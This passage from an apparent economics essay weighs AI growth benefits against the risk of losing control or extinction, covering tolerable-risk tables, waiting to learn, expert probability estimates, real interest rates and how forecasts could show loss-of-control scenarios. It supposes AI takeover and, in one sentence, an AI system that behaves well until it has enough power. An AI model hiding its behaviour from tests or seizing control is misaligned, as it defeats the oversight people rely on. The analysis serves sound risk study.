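All these answers also depend on what people would give up by refusing. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, the economy grows by 30 percent a year if AI takes over and by only 1.75 percent, a figure based on historical data, if it doesn't. Yet they expect transformative AI to raise growth above today's rate even if people stay in charge, and they never compare the risky takeover with that outcome.

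Including it makes the takeover less attractive. The next table keeps their main example and changes only how much growth people could have while in control.

| Growth if people keep control | Tolerable risk, their value of life | Tolerable risk, Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.17% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 5% |

Nobody has shown that an economy can grow by 10 percent a year indefinitely while people make the important decisions. But in the 100-day project example, growth stayed above 30 percent for five years before human decisions held it back. If supervised AI can deliver even a few decades of fast growth, people have much less to gain from a takeover than the comparison with 1.75 percent suggests.

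Jones's models have the same gap. They compare AI that brings both 10 percent growth and a risk of extinction with an economy that has no such AI. A finance ministry deciding how closely to supervise AI would need the models to include a third option, with some of the growth and some of the risk.

### Waiting to learn

Governments can also choose when to take a risk. Jones summarises Acemoglu and Lensman's work on gradual adoption as showing that delay can be best if a technology's harms are irreversible.

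A simple example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose AI would raise a country's output by 8.3 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the system is dangerous. If the country waits a year, it loses 8.3 percent of a year's output. Suppose also that a dangerous system would cause damage worth half a year's output, after which the country could switch it off and recover. The expected loss from adopting at once is then only 2.5 percent of a year's output, so the country should go ahead.

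If people could never regain control and all production ended, the country would also lose the output of every later year. At a 3 percent discount rate, that lost output is worth about 33 times one year's, so the expected loss is about 1.7 years' output. Waiting is then clearly better, provided that people use the year to find out whether the system is dangerous. Even if their tests caught only one dangerous system in ten, waiting would prevent an average loss of 0.17 years' output, twice the cost of waiting.

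The case for waiting disappears if tests reveal nothing, for instance because a system behaves well until it has enough power. The case is also weaker for a country with rivals, since they might adopt the same system and expose everyone to the danger.

### Where the probabilities come from

Every calculation so far relies on a guessed probability. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, puts it below 0.01 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says about 50 percent, and Yudkowsky says more than 95 percent. The heads of several leading AI companies have said about 10 to 25 percent. A group of forecasters with unusually accurate records put it at 0.38 percent.

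The difficulty remains when more people's estimates are combined. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 of those 5 percentage points. Forecasters there have little reason to predict extinction, because they couldn't receive points for a correct prediction if it happened.

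These estimates cover different outcomes and time periods. Some count only extinction, and others include permanent disempowerment. An estimate of extinction leaves out the chance that people lose control and survive. The probabilities of the separate steps are even less certain. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for their four probabilities, so they chose values that together match the totals various people have given.

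Better estimates of the risk would still leave people disagreeing about what to do. A 5 percent risk is slightly above the limit of 4.9 percent in Jones's second model at a coefficient of 2, and well above the limit of 1.9 percent at a coefficient of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, 5 percent is far below the limit in both cases. Two governments that agreed on the risk could therefore make opposite decisions if they disagreed about how much AI would reduce the death rate.

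### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be a better guide than surveys. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest.

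The reasoning follows from a standard equation, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also use. With a term added for extinction, it becomes

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth in consumption

With impatience of 1 percent, risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 4 percent. It would be 16 percent if investors expected 10 percent growth, and 7 percent if they expected 2 percent growth and a 3 percent yearly chance of extinction.

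On this argument, low long-term rates suggest that investors don't expect either outcome soon. High rates would be harder to interpret, because they could reflect hope, fear or heavy borrowing to build data centres. Rates also wouldn't show a loss of control that left people alive and no richer. And if people feared that AI would take their jobs, they might save more, which would push rates down just as the change approached.

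Investors can also be wrong. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, sees no sign that markets take the risk of extinction into account, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that markets are bad at pricing dangers that have never happened, especially those created by something profitable. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, mortgage lending built up a risk that investors recognised too late. An investor who expects extinction also has no good way to profit from being right. She could borrow money and spend it beforehand, but lenders would limit how much she could borrow.

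### What a forecaster can still report

A forecaster can make a productivity forecast more useful even without a reliable probability of losing control of AI. The easiest improvement is to state next to the number that it holds only if people keep control.

The forecaster can also show what happens if humans lose control of AI. Wynne and Derr's 2025 chart for the Dallas Fed included an extinction path, which showed the possibility to readers who would not have looked for it in a growth forecast. But the chart showed nothing between extinction and continued growth, so anyone who thought extinction far-fetched could ignore the risk. Trammell and Korinek likewise describe existential risk as the complete end of economic activity, and give no probabilities for their scenarios.

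Forecasts would be more useful if their scenarios included an expensive failure from which people recover, and one in which output keeps growing but people no longer control what it is for. Growiec suggests that forecasters use separate scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in 2030, 2040, 2050 or 2060. Like Kulveit, he warns that GDP could stop tracking what people consume, so forecasters should report consumption as well as GDP in any scenario where people lose control.

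Separate branches also prevent misleading averages. If the substantial scenario had a 5 percent chance of ending in zero output, expected GDP would be only 2.9 percent above its path without AI (0.95 × 1.083 ≈ 1.029). But actual GDP would be either 8.3 percent above that path or zero, so a ministry that planned for a 2.9 percent gain would underestimate GDP in 19 cases out of 20 and greatly overestimate it in the other.

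Finally, a forecaster can report the risk at which AI stops being worthwhile and leave readers to judge whether the real risk is higher. Sytsma did something similar when he calculated how large the benefits of safety would have to be to justify giving up agents. The calculation needn't assume the end of the world. If losing control would cut output by a fraction L below its path without AI, the gain disappears on average when

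p = gain / (gain + L)

In the substantial scenario, a failure that cut output by 10 percent would need a 45 percent chance of happening to cancel the gain. A failure that cut output by half would need a 14 percent chance. These figures count only output, so they should appear beside the lower ones that include the value of life.

People are probably more likely to lose control of AI in the scenarios with the fastest growth, so a single estimate of risk isn't the right comparison for every break-even figure.
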